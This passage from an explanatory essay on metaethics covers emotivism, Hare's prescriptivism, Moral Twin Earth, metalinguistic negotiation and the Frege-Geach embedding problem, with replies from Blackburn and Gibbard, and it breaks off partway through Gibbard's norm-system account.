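Ayer covered all this in a few pages and later admitted that his account needed more detail. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson supplied much of it in his paper *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) and his book *Ethics and Language* (1944). Stevenson thought that an account of "good" should meet three requirements. People must be able to disagree sensibly about what is good. Someone who comes to think a thing good must become more inclined to favour it, which Stevenson called the "magnetism" of goodness. And science alone must not be able to settle what is good. If "good" meant "approved of by most people", a man could accept that something was good without being drawn to it, and people could prove moral claims by taking a vote.

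Stevenson thought that earlier theories failed because they treated moral sentences as information about people's attitudes. If you tell a man that he ought not to steal, he may accept that you and nearly everyone else disapprove of stealing, and still have nothing against it himself. You would then feel that you had failed to convince him. Stevenson concluded that you were trying to change the man's attitude, and he compared the difference between his view and the older ones to that between irrigating a desert and describing it.

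Moral words suit this job because they have what Stevenson called emotive meaning, a tendency, built up over the history of a word's use, to produce feelings in hearers or to result from feelings in speakers. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same women, but a woman called an old maid will probably think the speaker is encouraging contempt for her, even if he means no harm. Stevenson distinguished emotive meaning from a speaker's purpose on a particular occasion. "I am loaded down with work" can be a piece of news, a hint that a visitor should leave, or a bid for sympathy, but the sentence means the same each time.

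Stevenson roughly translated "This is good" as "I do like this; do so as well". For moral uses, his 1944 book has "I approve of this; do so as well". "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" then becomes something like "You stole that money; I disapprove of that; do so as well". The report of disapproval can be true or false, as subjectivists say, but the command cannot. Stevenson warned that the translation is inaccurate because nobody can like or dislike something on command. Moral words work more by suggestion. His example was a mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat", knowing that they don't but hoping to make it true by saying it.

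### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Moore also objected that subjectivism rules out disagreement about values. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, and each is only reporting his own feelings, both may be telling the truth. Ayer saw that his own view had the same problem, since two men who merely express feelings do not contradict each other either. He replied that people never really argue about values. They argue about the facts of the case, such as what the agent intended or what the act led to, in the hope that an opponent who accepts the facts will come to feel as they do. If he accepts the facts and still feels differently, they give up arguing and resort to abuse. Ayer challenged readers to invent an argument about value that was not really about fact or logic.

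Stevenson could keep much of this without denying that people disagree about values. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes, and at least one of them wants to change the other's attitude. In Stevenson's example, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. They may know exactly what each of them wants and still disagree about where to go. They can also give reasons. One points out that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the other that Toscanini is conducting.

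Michael Ridge has questioned the condition that, for two people to disagree, one must want the other to change, because people can apparently disagree without knowing that the other exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* replies that being in disagreement is different from having a disagreement, and that Stevenson was mainly interested in the second.

For a moral case, suppose a cleaner called Rosa takes £200 from her employer's desk to pay her heating bill. Helen says this was wrong and Martin says it was not. Martin thinks the employer owed Rosa wages, but Helen shows him payslips that prove otherwise. Helen thinks another cleaner got the blame, but Martin finds out the employer never noticed the loss. They go on until they agree about all the facts, including whether Rosa could have borrowed the money and how cold her children would have been without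 it. Helen still disapproves because she cares a great deal about people leaving each other's property alone, and Martin still doesn't because he cares more about the children.

On Ayer's original account, Helen and Martin have nothing left to argue about. Stevenson would say that they still disagree in attitude, and that no rational method is certain to end the disagreement. But Martin can describe the cold flat so vividly that Helen begins to feel differently, and Helen can ask him to imagine finding his own desk empty. Stevenson described a similar dispute about unemployment relief between a sympathetic man and an unsympathetic one, and saw no reason to scorn such persuasion. In 1946 Ayer also accepted that people can disagree about values without contradicting each other.

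As with Nero, a realist can say that the two sides still disagree about one fact, whether Rosa acted wrongly. Stevenson had a better argument for the importance of attitudes. He imagined a man who says he is fully persuaded that what he did was wrong, and that this makes him keener to do it again. We would doubt that he really agreed with us. His example of a wage dispute between a union and a company supports the same point. If both sides came to support the same pay rise, their moral dispute would be over even if they still disagreed about the company's profits. These examples suggest that moral agreement involves agreement in attitude, although a realist can accept this and add that it also involves a shared belief.

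### Is moral argument only influence?

Critics objected that Stevenson had turned moral argument into mere influence. If Helen only wants to change Martin's attitude, a lie might serve her as well as a good argument. Stevenson replied that the suggestive force of a moral word usually only starts a discussion, and that people then influence each other mostly by giving reasons. He thought reasons support a moral judgement as "We'll catch cold" supports "Close the door". They show the hearer how the judgement bears on things he cares about, but do not prove it. He also pointed out that people may enter a moral discussion willing to change their own attitudes.

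This helps with lies, because a lie gives the hearer a false belief, and anyone can criticise it for that. It helps less with true statements that persuade people for bad reasons. Helen might win Martin over by mentioning that Rosa is a foreigner. Stevenson could condemn this, but on his account he would be expressing an attitude towards a way of persuading people, and someone with a different attitude would not be making a mistake. He accepted such consequences, and held that an arms manufacturer who calls war good uses the word as properly as someone who calls peace good. Some critics wanted a moral truth to guide their attitudes, but he replied that he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about.

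W. D. Ross raised a related difficulty about judgements that cannot influence the person judged. Someone who says that Brutus ought not to have killed Caesar is not trying to stop Brutus. Stevenson could reply that the speaker may still influence listeners, but a person can also make the judgement alone and tell no one. Stevenson treated private moral uncertainty as a kind of disagreement with oneself, and later regretted writing so little about it.

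Yale denied Stevenson tenure, apparently because he had concluded in the middle of the Second World War that reason may be unable to settle some moral disputes. According to *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, philosophers who wanted to condemn the horrors of the war in absolute terms found it inadequate to say that they were merely expressing feelings. Emotivism flourished in the 1940s and 1950s but largely gave way to other theories, especially that of R. M. Hare, who compared moral judgements to commands that apply to everyone in similar circumstances.

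### Which feeling is the moral one?

Ayer said that "wrong" expresses "a special sort of moral disapproval", but he did not say what makes it moral. People also disapprove of bad grammar and ugly buildings. If moral disapproval is what people feel towards acts they think wrong, the explanation is circular, because it uses the word it is meant to explain. If it is just dislike or disgust, "Stealing is wrong" seems to mean no more than "Stealing is disgusting". The problem was pressing for Ayer because he gave the same account of "hideous" as of "wrong".

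Ayer left it to psychologists to describe the feelings that different moral words express. He later remarked that people approve and disapprove morally of types of action more than of particular actions. This doesn't separate moral disapproval from dislike, since someone can dislike a type of thing, such as loud ties, without disapproving of it morally. Hume had said that people feel moral disapproval, unlike private dislike, from a general point of view. An emotivist could adopt this distinction, although people can also view buildings fairly impartially.

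Stevenson suggested that when something a person merely likes does badly, he is disappointed, but when something he morally approves of does badly, he is indignant or shocked. He called this distinction rough and inaccurate, but it does separate Helen's attitude towards the theft from her attitude towards an ugly tie. However, people are often indignant because they think someone has done wrong, so an emotivist has to say what indignation is without mentioning that thought. Someone may also judge that his own small lie was wrong without feeling anything as strong as shock.

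Allan Gibbard gave a more exact answer in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that calling an act wrong is roughly saying that it would be rational to blame a normal person who did it deliberately or carelessly. Blaming someone, in this sense, means thinking it rational for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him. When people call these feelings rational, they express their acceptance of norms that permit such feelings. This separates wrong acts from ugly buildings, because someone can think a building hideous without accepting any norm under which the architect should feel guilty. The account works only if psychologists can identify guilt and resentment without describing them as responses to wrongdoing. If guilt is simply the feeling of having done wrong, Gibbard's account has the same circularity problem as Ayer's.

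## When two communities call different things good

R. M. Hare agreed with Ayer and Stevenson that moral words do more than describe, but he thought they had confused telling someone to do something with getting him to do it. A sergeant who says "Shut the door" has given the same order whether or not anyone obeys. Hare wanted to explain moral words by what speakers do when they use them, not by how they influence hearers. One of his arguments in *The Language of Morals* (1952) uses a story about a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals.

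The missionary and the islanders both use the word "good" to praise people and actions in general. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to people who are bold and burly and "collect more scalps than average". The islanders find his choice odd, but they understand that he is praising those people. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the story's stereotype of native peoples. They discuss it because it is a famous example of a common kind of argument, which moves from the fact that two people disagree to a conclusion about what their words mean.

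### Commending and describing

Hare thought "good" has two kinds of meaning. Its evaluative meaning is that the speaker commends something. Its descriptive meaning is the information hearers can get from the word if they know the speaker's standards. For example, if a cook calls a knife good, hearers who know the cook's standards can infer that it is sharp. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, a summary of a book by Hare's son, Hare treated sharpness as a criterion for calling knives good, not as part of what "good" means. He called the choice of such a criterion a "decision of principle".

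Hare thought that a moral judgement about action commits the speaker to a kind of command. Rudolf Carnap had already claimed that "Killing is evil" means the same as "Do not kill". But a sergeant can order one soldier to dig and let another just like him rest, and Hare thought that no one can make moral judgements this selectively. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, someone who calls an act wrong also condemns every relevantly similar act, at any time and place, including their own. Philosophers call this theory universal prescriptivism.

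Hare held that a moral judgement commits the speaker to judging relevantly similar cases the same way, and this gave him a form of argument Stevenson didn't have. On Stevenson's account, when Helen asked Martin to imagine finding his own desk empty, she was trying to change his attitude to Rosa's theft. On Hare's account, she was also testing whether Martin could stand by his judgement that the theft was not wrong. That judgement commits him to accepting that a cleaner in Rosa's position may take money from him. If he can't accept that, he has to withdraw the judgement or find a relevant difference between the two cases. If he can, Helen has not shown that he is inconsistent.

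Hare also thought that anyone who sincerely accepts a moral judgement will be disposed to act on it. So, like a defender of Hume, he had to say that the tax cheat who feels no reluctance does not fully mean it when he calls cheating wrong.

When the missionary says that killing people for their scalps is not good, he prescribes that nobody do it. The islanders prescribe collecting as many scalps as possible, and nobody can follow both prescriptions. Hare's argument about the word "good" goes roughly like this:

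1. The missionary and the islanders disagree about who is good.
2. If the people a community calls good determined what it means by "good", the word would mean something like "doing no murder" to the missionary and "productive of maximum scalps" to the islanders.
3. In that case they would not disagree, because both could accept that a gentle man has committed no murders and has no scalps.
4. Therefore, "good" means the same to both sides, and what it means is that the speaker commends something.

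The story doesn't fully support the last step. Moore could say that both sides use "good" for the same indefinable quality and that one side is wrong about who has it. The story only counts against theories that say a community's pattern of use fixes what "good" means. Hare needs other arguments to rule out Moore's quality, such as Ayer's complaint that nobody can say how to detect it.

Philippa Foot also denied that people can simply choose their criteria for calling something good. If the islanders praised people only for blinking three times before meals, the missionary would probably begin to doubt that their word was a word of praise. Collecting scalps is easier to understand as a criterion because it takes courage, which the missionary may admire too. This suggests that there are limits to what people can commend, although they could be wide enough to include both collecting scalps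 and being gentle.

### Words such as "cruel"

Some words, which philosophers call thick terms, have a more definite description built into them than "good" does. Someone who calls a man cruel to his dog says, roughly, that he makes it suffer and does not care, and she also condemns him for it. This description varies much less between communities than the criteria for "good", which change while the commendation stays the same. If the islanders had a word for making captives suffer and used it as praise, the missionary could not translate it as "cruel" without adding an explanation.

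The evaluation in a thick term such as "brave" can be weak. The missionary might call a raider brave and add that he is wicked, or he might call him only fearless because he doesn't want to praise him. Pekka Väyrynen, whom Plunkett and Sundell cite, holds that only the description belongs to the meaning of a thick term, so on his view the praise or blame must come from somewhere else, such as what people usually think of things that fit the description.

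The descriptive part of "cruel" is hard to state separately from the evaluation. Dentists cause pain without being cruel, and a teacher can be cruel to a child without hurting him physically. Defining a cruel act as one that causes unjustifiable suffering already evaluates the act. An expressivist can reply that people who share an attitude may group acts together because of it, even if they have no neutral word for the group.

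Some later expressivists, including Frank Jackson and Michael Ridge, extended this mixture of description and attitude to "wrong" itself. On these hybrid theories, "Lying is wrong" attributes a property to lying and expresses disapproval of that property. Two communities could then use the word to attribute different properties while expressing the same kind of attitude.

### Moral Twin Earth

Realists later found a theory of reference that seemed to suit them, based on words like "water". In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the lakes and oceans contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, which he called XYZ. He thought the Twin Earth word "water" refers to XYZ, while the Earth word refers to H2O. If an Earthling says "Water is H2O" and a Twin Earthling says "Water is not H2O", both are right and they do not disagree.

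Richard Boyd defended a similar theory of moral words in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). On his view, "good" refers to the natural property that causally regulates people's use of the word. Roughly, this means people's dealings with the property shape what they call good, so that over time they tend to get better at recognising it. Boyd thought goodness is a cluster of things that are good for human beings, held together by psychological and social mechanisms. Moore's open question argument fails to refute this theory for the same reason it fails to show that water is not H2O.

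In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment they called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, persons and institutions, much as people on Earth do. But the natural property that regulates the use of each word there is different from the one that does so on Earth. If Boyd's theory is correct, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.

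Plunkett and Sundell imagine a meeting between Bob from Earth and Chris from Moral Twin Earth. Bob uses "morally right" to mean something like "producing the most happiness overall", and Chris uses it to mean something like "in accord with Kant's Categorical Imperative", which roughly tells people to act only on principles that everyone could follow. Bob says that lying to make people happy is often right, and Chris answers that it never is. If they are like the two speakers in Putnam's case, both may be saying something true, but about different properties. Horgan and Timmons think it is far more natural to say that Bob and Chris disagree about morality, and conclude that Boyd's theory is false.

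In a survey of the debate, McPherson counts Moral Twin Earth and the open question argument as the two most influential objections to realist theories of moral language. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think that any naturalist realism open to the Twin Earth objection is hopeless.

So far the argument only counts against one theory of reference. An argument for expressivism must add that Bob and Chris mean the same by "right" because both use it to express the same kind of attitude, such as a plan about what to do. This would explain why they disagree, but a realist can explain it too. Dunaway (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, appeals to the idea that some properties attract reference more strongly than others. If one moral property attracts it strongly enough, "right" could refer to that property on both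 planets even though people apply the word differently. Bob or Chris would then be wrong about lying. But the realist has to explain why that property attracts reference so strongly without assuming that it is the one people ought to care about.

### Is the intuition evidence?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, accepts for the sake of argument that people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence about what moral words mean. In Putnam's case, readers use their own word "water" to say whether the liquid in the lakes is water. In Horgan and Timmons's case, they have to judge whether an English word means the same as a word in a language that nobody speaks. People who speak English well may have no special ability to do this.

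Dowell points out that children learn words from very limited experience. A blind child may know water by its feel and taste and find it only in bathtubs and sippy cups. She can still talk about water with other people, although her way of recognising it would mislead her on Twin Earth. Children also learn moral words early. If understanding "right" required knowing which words in every imaginable language have the same meaning as "right", they would need the skills of a linguist working out an unknown language.

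Dowell uses Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning to show that a realist can do without this requirement. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. They often slap when there is none, but a slap still means danger, because taking cover is useful only when there is danger. On Millikan's theory, what a descriptive word refers to similarly depends on what has made its use worthwhile in the past, which speakers may not know. If moral words work in the same way, whether Bob and Chris mean the same by "right" is an empirical question, and their strong feeling that they disagree does not settle it.

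Dowell also notices that the thought experiment can assume what it is meant to prove. Many linguists count words with different meanings as different words, so saying that the Twin Earthlings use the word "right" already suggests that they mean what we do by it. Horgan and Timmons can avoid this by giving the Twin Earthlings a new word, "R", that plays a similar role in their lives. Hare's story about the missionary needs the same correction.

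If Dowell is right, the intuition is not evidence against Boyd, but expressivists also lose one of their arguments. The missionary and the islanders are still clearly in conflict, because he wants to stop what they want to go on doing. We can see this without knowing what their words refer to. Stevenson called this kind of conflict disagreement in attitude, and two people can disagree in this way even if their words mean different things.

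### Disagreeing about how to use a word

David Copp gave a realist answer to Horgan and Timmons in *Milk, Honey, and the Good Life on Moral Twin Earth* (2000). Dowell lists him among philosophers who think the intuition is compatible with treating moral words like ordinary descriptive ones, or with a similar theory. A realist could argue, for example, that Bob has no better translation for Chris's "right" than "right", because both men use their word to decide how to treat people. That translation would seem natural even if the two words referred to different properties. In *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000), Horgan and Timmons replied that Copp's attempts to escape their argument only made the difficulties for realists clearer.

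Plunkett and Sundell see Copp's answer as similar to their own, which they base on a general account of disagreement. Suppose someone says that a helium nucleus has one proton and someone else replies that it has two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The two still disagree, because the first speaker believes there is exactly one proton and has conveyed this. People can therefore disagree even when what they literally say is consistent.

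Two communities can also disagree when they mean different things by a word. In Plunkett and Sundell's example, two cooks taste the same chilli, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but they set different thresholds for "spicy", and each is urging the other to accept their own. The choice matters because they are less likely to add more spice once they have called the dish spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation.

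A more serious example is a dispute about whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations and uses "torture" for inflicting severe suffering in order to punish someone or get information. The other follows the US Justice Department's former practice and uses it only for pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. Each may say something true in his own sense of the word. But in a debate about how to treat prisoners, each also promotes his own sense as the appropriate one, and which sense prevails can greatly affect how prisoners are treated.

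In the same way, Bob and Chris may disagree about which concept should guide their lives. They disagreed about this even before they met. This explanation also helps subjectivists. If "right" means "approved of by my community", two people from different communities can both speak the truth and still disagree about which community's standards to use.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that arguing over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disagreement about values. People may do so just to avoid confusion, as when two colleagues have to agree on what counts as a "draft". The dispute about "torture" is a moral one because the speakers also care about how people ought to treat prisoners.

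The explanation is weakest for the most basic evaluative words, as Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge. They say that Bob and Chris disagree about which concept they *should* use. But Bob and Chris might also use "should" differently. If so, it doesn't help to say they disagree about how they should use "should", because that description contains the disputed word. Perhaps people can disagree about what they should do only if they already share a meaning for "should".

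Expressivists can therefore still use the argument from disagreement, but only for the most basic words, and they would first have to show which words those are. Gibbard explained "good" in terms of "rational", while other philosophers do the reverse. A realist could even accept expressivism about the final "ought", the one that settles what to do, and still keep a theory like Boyd's for "morally right".

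### Learning "good" from one community

Suppose a child grows up on Hare's island, or engineers train a computer program on thousands of descriptions of people that islanders have marked "good" or "not good". The child or the program could learn to predict what the islanders will say about someone new. Another program could learn the missionary's use of "good" equally well. The two programs would give opposite verdicts on a gentle man who has no scalps. More examples from the islanders would improve the first program's predictions of what they say, but would not make it agree with the second.

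Such a learner could still correct some of the islanders' mistakes. Suppose they stop praising a man when they discover he took his scalps from people who were already dead. The learner could then work out that another admired man does not deserve his reputation by the islanders' own standards. But the examples give it no similar reason to think the standards themselves are mistaken.

On Hare's account, the learner has picked up the descriptive meaning of the islanders' "good". This does not show that the learner commends anyone, since an anthropologist could predict the islanders' verdicts equally well and disapprove of them all. On Boyd's account, the learner may have learned to recognise the property that regulates the islanders' use of the word, but their current verdicts could be a poor guide to it. In 1750 people recognised water by its look and taste, so a learner trained on their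 verdicts might have accepted XYZ as water. If "good" refers to the same property everywhere, as defenders of reference magnetism suggest, a community that often misjudges goodness will teach the learner its errors.

On any of these accounts, a learner can predict very accurately how one community uses "good" without any evidence about whether that community is right. Adding the missionary's verdicts to the islanders' examples would show the learner that people disagree, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each side, as engineers do when they train a reward model on judgements from raters who disagree.

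## Moral words inside "if" sentences

Ayer, Stevenson and Hare explained moral words by what a speaker does when she calls an act wrong or a person good. But people often use these words without judging anything. Someone who says "I wonder whether lying is wrong", or "If lying is wrong, he will be sure to do it", has not disapproved of lying. Expressivists have to explain what "wrong" means in such sentences. This is called the embedding problem, because the moral sentence sits inside a longer one, or the Frege-Geach problem, after the logician Gottlob Frege and the philosopher Peter Geach. In *Expressing Moral Belief*, Hengst (2022) still calls it the most notorious semantic problem for expressivists.

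### Geach's argument

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, imagined a father who reasons roughly like this:

1. If tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens. Anyone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. But an argument of this form is valid only if its words keep their meanings throughout. For example, "If Anna is at the bank, her shoes are muddy" and "Anna is at the bank" don't imply that her shoes are muddy if "bank" means a river bank in the first sentence and a financial bank in the second.

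Suppose that "bad" is only a word for condemning things. When the father says "Tormenting the cat is bad", he condemns tormenting the cat. When he states the first premise, he puts the same words after "if" and condemns nothing. A boy who sees no harm in tormenting cats could accept that premise, because the boy may think that the two acts are equally bad or equally innocent. So if the meaning of "bad" is only to condemn, the word cannot mean the same in both premises, and the father's argument is as faulty as the one about Anna's shoes. But the father's argument is plainly valid, so the meaning of "bad" must include more than condemning.

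Geach based this argument on a principle he credited to Frege, that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. A speaker who puts "if" before a sentence normally isn't asserting it, though a listener who misses the "if" may think she is. *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida 2016) explains that Geach, in a 1960 paper, distinguished calling a thing bad from predicating "bad" of it. The father predicates "bad" of tormenting the cat in both premises, but he calls it bad only in the second. Geach concluded that philosophers should explain calling a thing bad in terms of predicating "bad" of it, and that the emotivists and Hare had done the reverse.

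An expressivist might reply that a word can have one use on its own and another after "if". Geach answered that when the two sentences are premises of the same argument, the word must have the same meaning in both for the argument to work. An expressivist might instead draw on Gilbert Ryle's view that an "if" sentence is a licence to infer one thing from another, not a premise. The father's "if" sentence would then permit him to move from condemning one act to condemning the other. Geach objected that if "P, therefore Q" is not valid, no licence can make it valid. The full argument, with the "if" sentence as a premise, is valid without any licence.

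The American philosopher John Searle raised the same objection in 1962. He accepted that people who call something good usually commend it. But he thought it was a fallacy to conclude that this explains what "good" means, and he named it the speech act fallacy. An account of a word's meaning has to fit every sentence that uses the word literally, including questions such as "Is this good?" According to Hurka's *The Speech Act Fallacy Fallacy*, Searle made this charge against Hare and anyone else who says that a word's function is to indicate that the speaker is performing a certain speech act. Some people credit W. D. Ross with an earlier version, from 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

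### What an answer would need

Duarte d'Almeida argues that Geach refuted only one way of defending the theory that "bad" is a word for condemning, though Geach thought he had refuted the theory itself. Some philosophers had reasoned that because people use "bad" to condemn things, its meaning must lie in that use and not in any description. Geach showed that this does not follow. But someone may have other reasons to deny that moral sentences describe facts, such as doubts about what kind of facts these would be. She can accept everything Geach said about "if" and look for another account of what "bad" means.

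Such an account should explain how people understand a long sentence they have never heard before from the meanings of its parts. It should also explain why arguments like the father's are valid, without attributing attitudes to people that they obviously don't have. The last two requirements are hard to meet together. If "bad" expresses disapproval everywhere, the father's argument is valid, but the account implies that he disapproves of tormenting the cat merely because he used the word in an "if" sentence. If "bad" expresses disapproval only when a sentence like "Tormenting the cat is bad" is said on its own, the account avoids that implication, but the word seems to change its meaning halfway through his argument.

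Hare had already given a reason to think that sentences can stand in logical relations without being true or false, so expressivists may be able to meet these requirements. Commands are neither true nor false, but they seem to have a logic. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" lead to "Take an umbrella", much as "If it is raining, you will take an umbrella" and "It is raining" lead to "You will take an umbrella". Hare explained the similarity by dividing each sentence into a part that represents a state of affairs, here your taking an umbrella, and a part that shows whether the speaker is asserting it or ordering it. He hoped that words like "if" belong to the first part, so that the same logic would apply to assertions and commands.

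But the command in Hare's example comes after "then", while the father's argument has a moral sentence after "if", where a command would be ungrammatical. We can't say "If don't torment the cat, then don't get your little brother to do it." Geach praised Hare as the only philosopher of his kind who had tried to explain how a condemnation could serve as a premise, but he didn't think anything in Hare's work was likely to explain the father's reasoning.

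### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

Simon Blackburn gave a more detailed answer in *Spreading the Word* (1984), where he spent one of nine chapters on projectivism about morals and a claim he called quasi-realism (Wright 1985). A quasi-realist thinks that moral judgements begin as attitudes, but that people are still entitled to express them using all the grammar of factual statements, including by putting them after "if".

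Blackburn imagined a language that has no word for "bad" but has a sign, "B!", for booing things, and another, "H!", for cheering them. In this language, the father says "B!(tormenting the cat)". To translate his "if" sentence, Blackburn suggested that people can also cheer and boo attitudes. With the cat in place of Blackburn's example, which was about lying, the translation is:

H!( |B!(tormenting the cat)| ; |B!(getting your little brother to torment the cat)| )

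The bars show that the speaker is talking about an attitude rather than expressing it, and the semicolon means that one attitude follows on the other. So the father approves of people who, if they disapprove of tormenting the cat, also disapprove of getting a little brother to do it. In other words, he disapproves of the combination of disapproving of the tormenting and not minding that someone gets his brother to do it. This is a higher-order attitude, an attitude towards other attitudes, and the father can have it whatever he thinks about tormenting cats.

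Suppose Leo accepts both premises but not the conclusion. He disapproves of tormenting the cat but not of getting his brother to do it. Because he accepts the "if" sentence, he also disapproves of anyone with this combination of attitudes. Blackburn said that such a person has a "fractured sensibility", which cannot itself be an object of approval. On his account, this clash makes it wrong to accept the premises and reject the conclusion.

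To allow such translations, Blackburn needed a broader view of words like "and" and "if" than logic textbooks give. In the textbooks, these words form sentences whose truth depends on the truth of their parts. Brighouse (1990), in *Blackburn's Projectivism*, illustrates the need for a broader view with "Hump that barge and tote that pole!", where "and" joins two commands, neither of which is true or false. Blackburn proposed that "and" joins commitments, which can be beliefs, attitudes or commands, and that a person accepts the whole if she accepts each part. He thought people invented the word "bad", and began to treat their attitudes as if they were judgements, because this makes it easier to debate those attitudes and notice when they clash.

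### A moral fault or a logical one?

Blackburn's account may attribute the wrong kind of fault to Leo. Suppose Nadia disapproves of people who envy their friends, but envies a friend herself. She has an attitude that she disapproves of, but she hasn't contradicted herself. On Blackburn's account, Leo is in the same position. He has failed to live up to his own standard for combining attitudes, which is a moral fault. But accepting the father's premises and rejecting his conclusion is a logical fault, which even a person with no views about cats or little brothers could point out.

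G. F. Schueler raised this objection in 1988. Wright also raised it in his 1987 Oxford lecture, *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, as did Mark van Roojen in a 1996 paper.

Van Roojen also argued that Blackburn's explanation would imply contradictions where there are none. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is odd to say, but both halves could be true, so it isn't a contradiction. The same seems to hold for "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, someone who explains logical inconsistency by a practical clash between states of mind has to count the sentence about laughing as a contradiction, because the speaker's states of mind clash. The alternative is to say that such clashes amount to inconsistency only when the sentences are moral, which looks arbitrary.

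A related difficulty is that two sentences can express the same attitude but differ in what they entail. The father could have said "I disapprove of people who mind tormenting the cat but don't mind getting their brothers to do it." This also expresses the higher-order attitude, but together with "Tormenting the cat is bad" it doesn't entail that getting your brother to do it is bad. Some expressivists reply that the two sentences express the attitude in different senses of "express", and that only one sense matters for logic. The "I disapprove" sentence reports the father's attitude, so this reply relies on the distinction between expressing and reporting that expressivists need anyway.

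Brighouse objected that many "if" sentences mix morals and facts, such as "If Mrs Thatcher is evil then she will win the next election." This is good English, but it is hard to say what the speaker would be approving of. The speaker isn't endorsing a combination of disapproval and an election result, or saying that their disapproval will help Mrs Thatcher to win. And on Blackburn's account the sentence cannot express an ordinary belief, because one half of it expresses an attitude that is neither true nor false. Brighouse admitted that he could not prove that Blackburn had no way of translating it. But he thought that Blackburn needed a systematic method for translating moral sentences, rather than a special solution for the difficult ones.

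In *Attitudes and Contents* (1988), Blackburn gave a different answer that doesn't use higher-order attitudes. He said that anyone who accepts the father's "if" sentence is committed to either rejecting "Tormenting the cat is bad" or accepting "Getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad". He compared this to being tied to a tree with two branches, where a person who finds one branch closed has to take the other. Leo has closed the first branch by disapproving of tormenting the cat, so he is committed to disapproving of getting his brother to do it. He can no longer say that he has merely failed to be the kind of person he approves of.

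This version handles mixed sentences better, because one branch can be an attitude and the other a belief about an election. But it explains what follows from the commitment more clearly than what the commitment is. It also relies on the idea of rejecting a moral sentence, and an expressivist has to explain what attitude that involves.

### Two shortcuts

Some philosophers think expressivists can avoid all this by adopting minimalism about truth, the view that sentences are true only in the thin sense that many expressivists now accept. In this sense, "Tormenting the cat is bad" is true if and only if tormenting the cat is bad. Logic textbooks explain "if" by how the truth of the whole sentence depends on the truth of its parts. Perhaps that explanation also works for moral sentences if they can be true in this thin sense.

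James Dreier uses an invented word to argue that the minimalist answer is too easy. Suppose people get Bob's attention by calling "Hiyo, Bob!" and later say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the grammar of a statement, so people can put it after "if" and apply the usual rules for reasoning with "if", "and" and "or". But Dreier suspects that we still wouldn't know what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means. The same goes for "bad" if we know only that people use it to condemn things and that it fits grammatically into longer sentences. Philosophers still disagree about what else, if anything, a minimalist needs to add.

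Hybrid theorists think that words like "wrong" and "bad" describe acts as well as express attitudes, and they use the description to explain why moral arguments are valid. Suppose that the father morally disapproves of all and only the acts that cause needless pain. On one version of the theory, when he calls tormenting the cat bad, he attributes to it the property of causing needless pain. "Bad" contributes this property to both premises, so his argument has the same logic as an ordinary argument about needless pain.

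A drawback is that the property depends on what the speaker happens to disapprove of. A hearer who doesn't know the father's attitudes cannot tell which property he has attributed to the act. If a neighbour disapproves of all and only what God forbids, the neighbour and the father attribute different properties when they use the word. They may then both be saying something true when they seem to disagree, like Bob and Chris on the two Earths.

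Other hybrid theorists avoid this problem by comparing moral words to slurs, which describe people in a fixed way and also express contempt for them. A slur is still insulting after "if". Geach himself noticed that some expressions still make an assertion inside an "if" clause. Someone who says "If Anna is under the illusion that the shop is open, she will waste a journey" has asserted that the shop is closed. A hybrid theorist can say that the father similarly expresses disapproval of a certain property even in his "if" sentence, without saying that tormenting the cat has it. This explains why the argument is valid, but a realist could give the same explanation, and the hybrid theorist, like the realist, must still say which property "bad" describes.

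### Gibbard's systems of norms

Allan Gibbard's answer in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) doesn't require "bad" to describe anything. He represented a moral judgement by the systems of norms that it rules out. A system of norms is a set of rules that forbid, allow or require acts. Most people don't have a complete system in mind. Someone who thinks that tormenting the cat is bad rules out every system that allows it, but if she has no view about eating meat, she leaves open many systems that differ about meat.

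For the father's argument, only two acts matter. A system either forbids or allows each of them, so there are four possibilities:

| System | Tormenting the cat | Getting your little brother to torment the cat |
|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| B | Forbidden | Allowed |
| C | Allowed | Forbidden |
| D | Allowed | Allowed |

"Tormenting the cat is bad" leaves open A and B, the systems that forbid tormenting the cat. "Getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad" leaves open A and C. The "if" sentence rules out only B, which forbids tormenting the cat but lets you get your brother to do it, so A, C and D remain open.

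Someone who accepts both premises leaves open only the systems that appear in both sets:

{A, C, D} ∩ {A, B} = {A}

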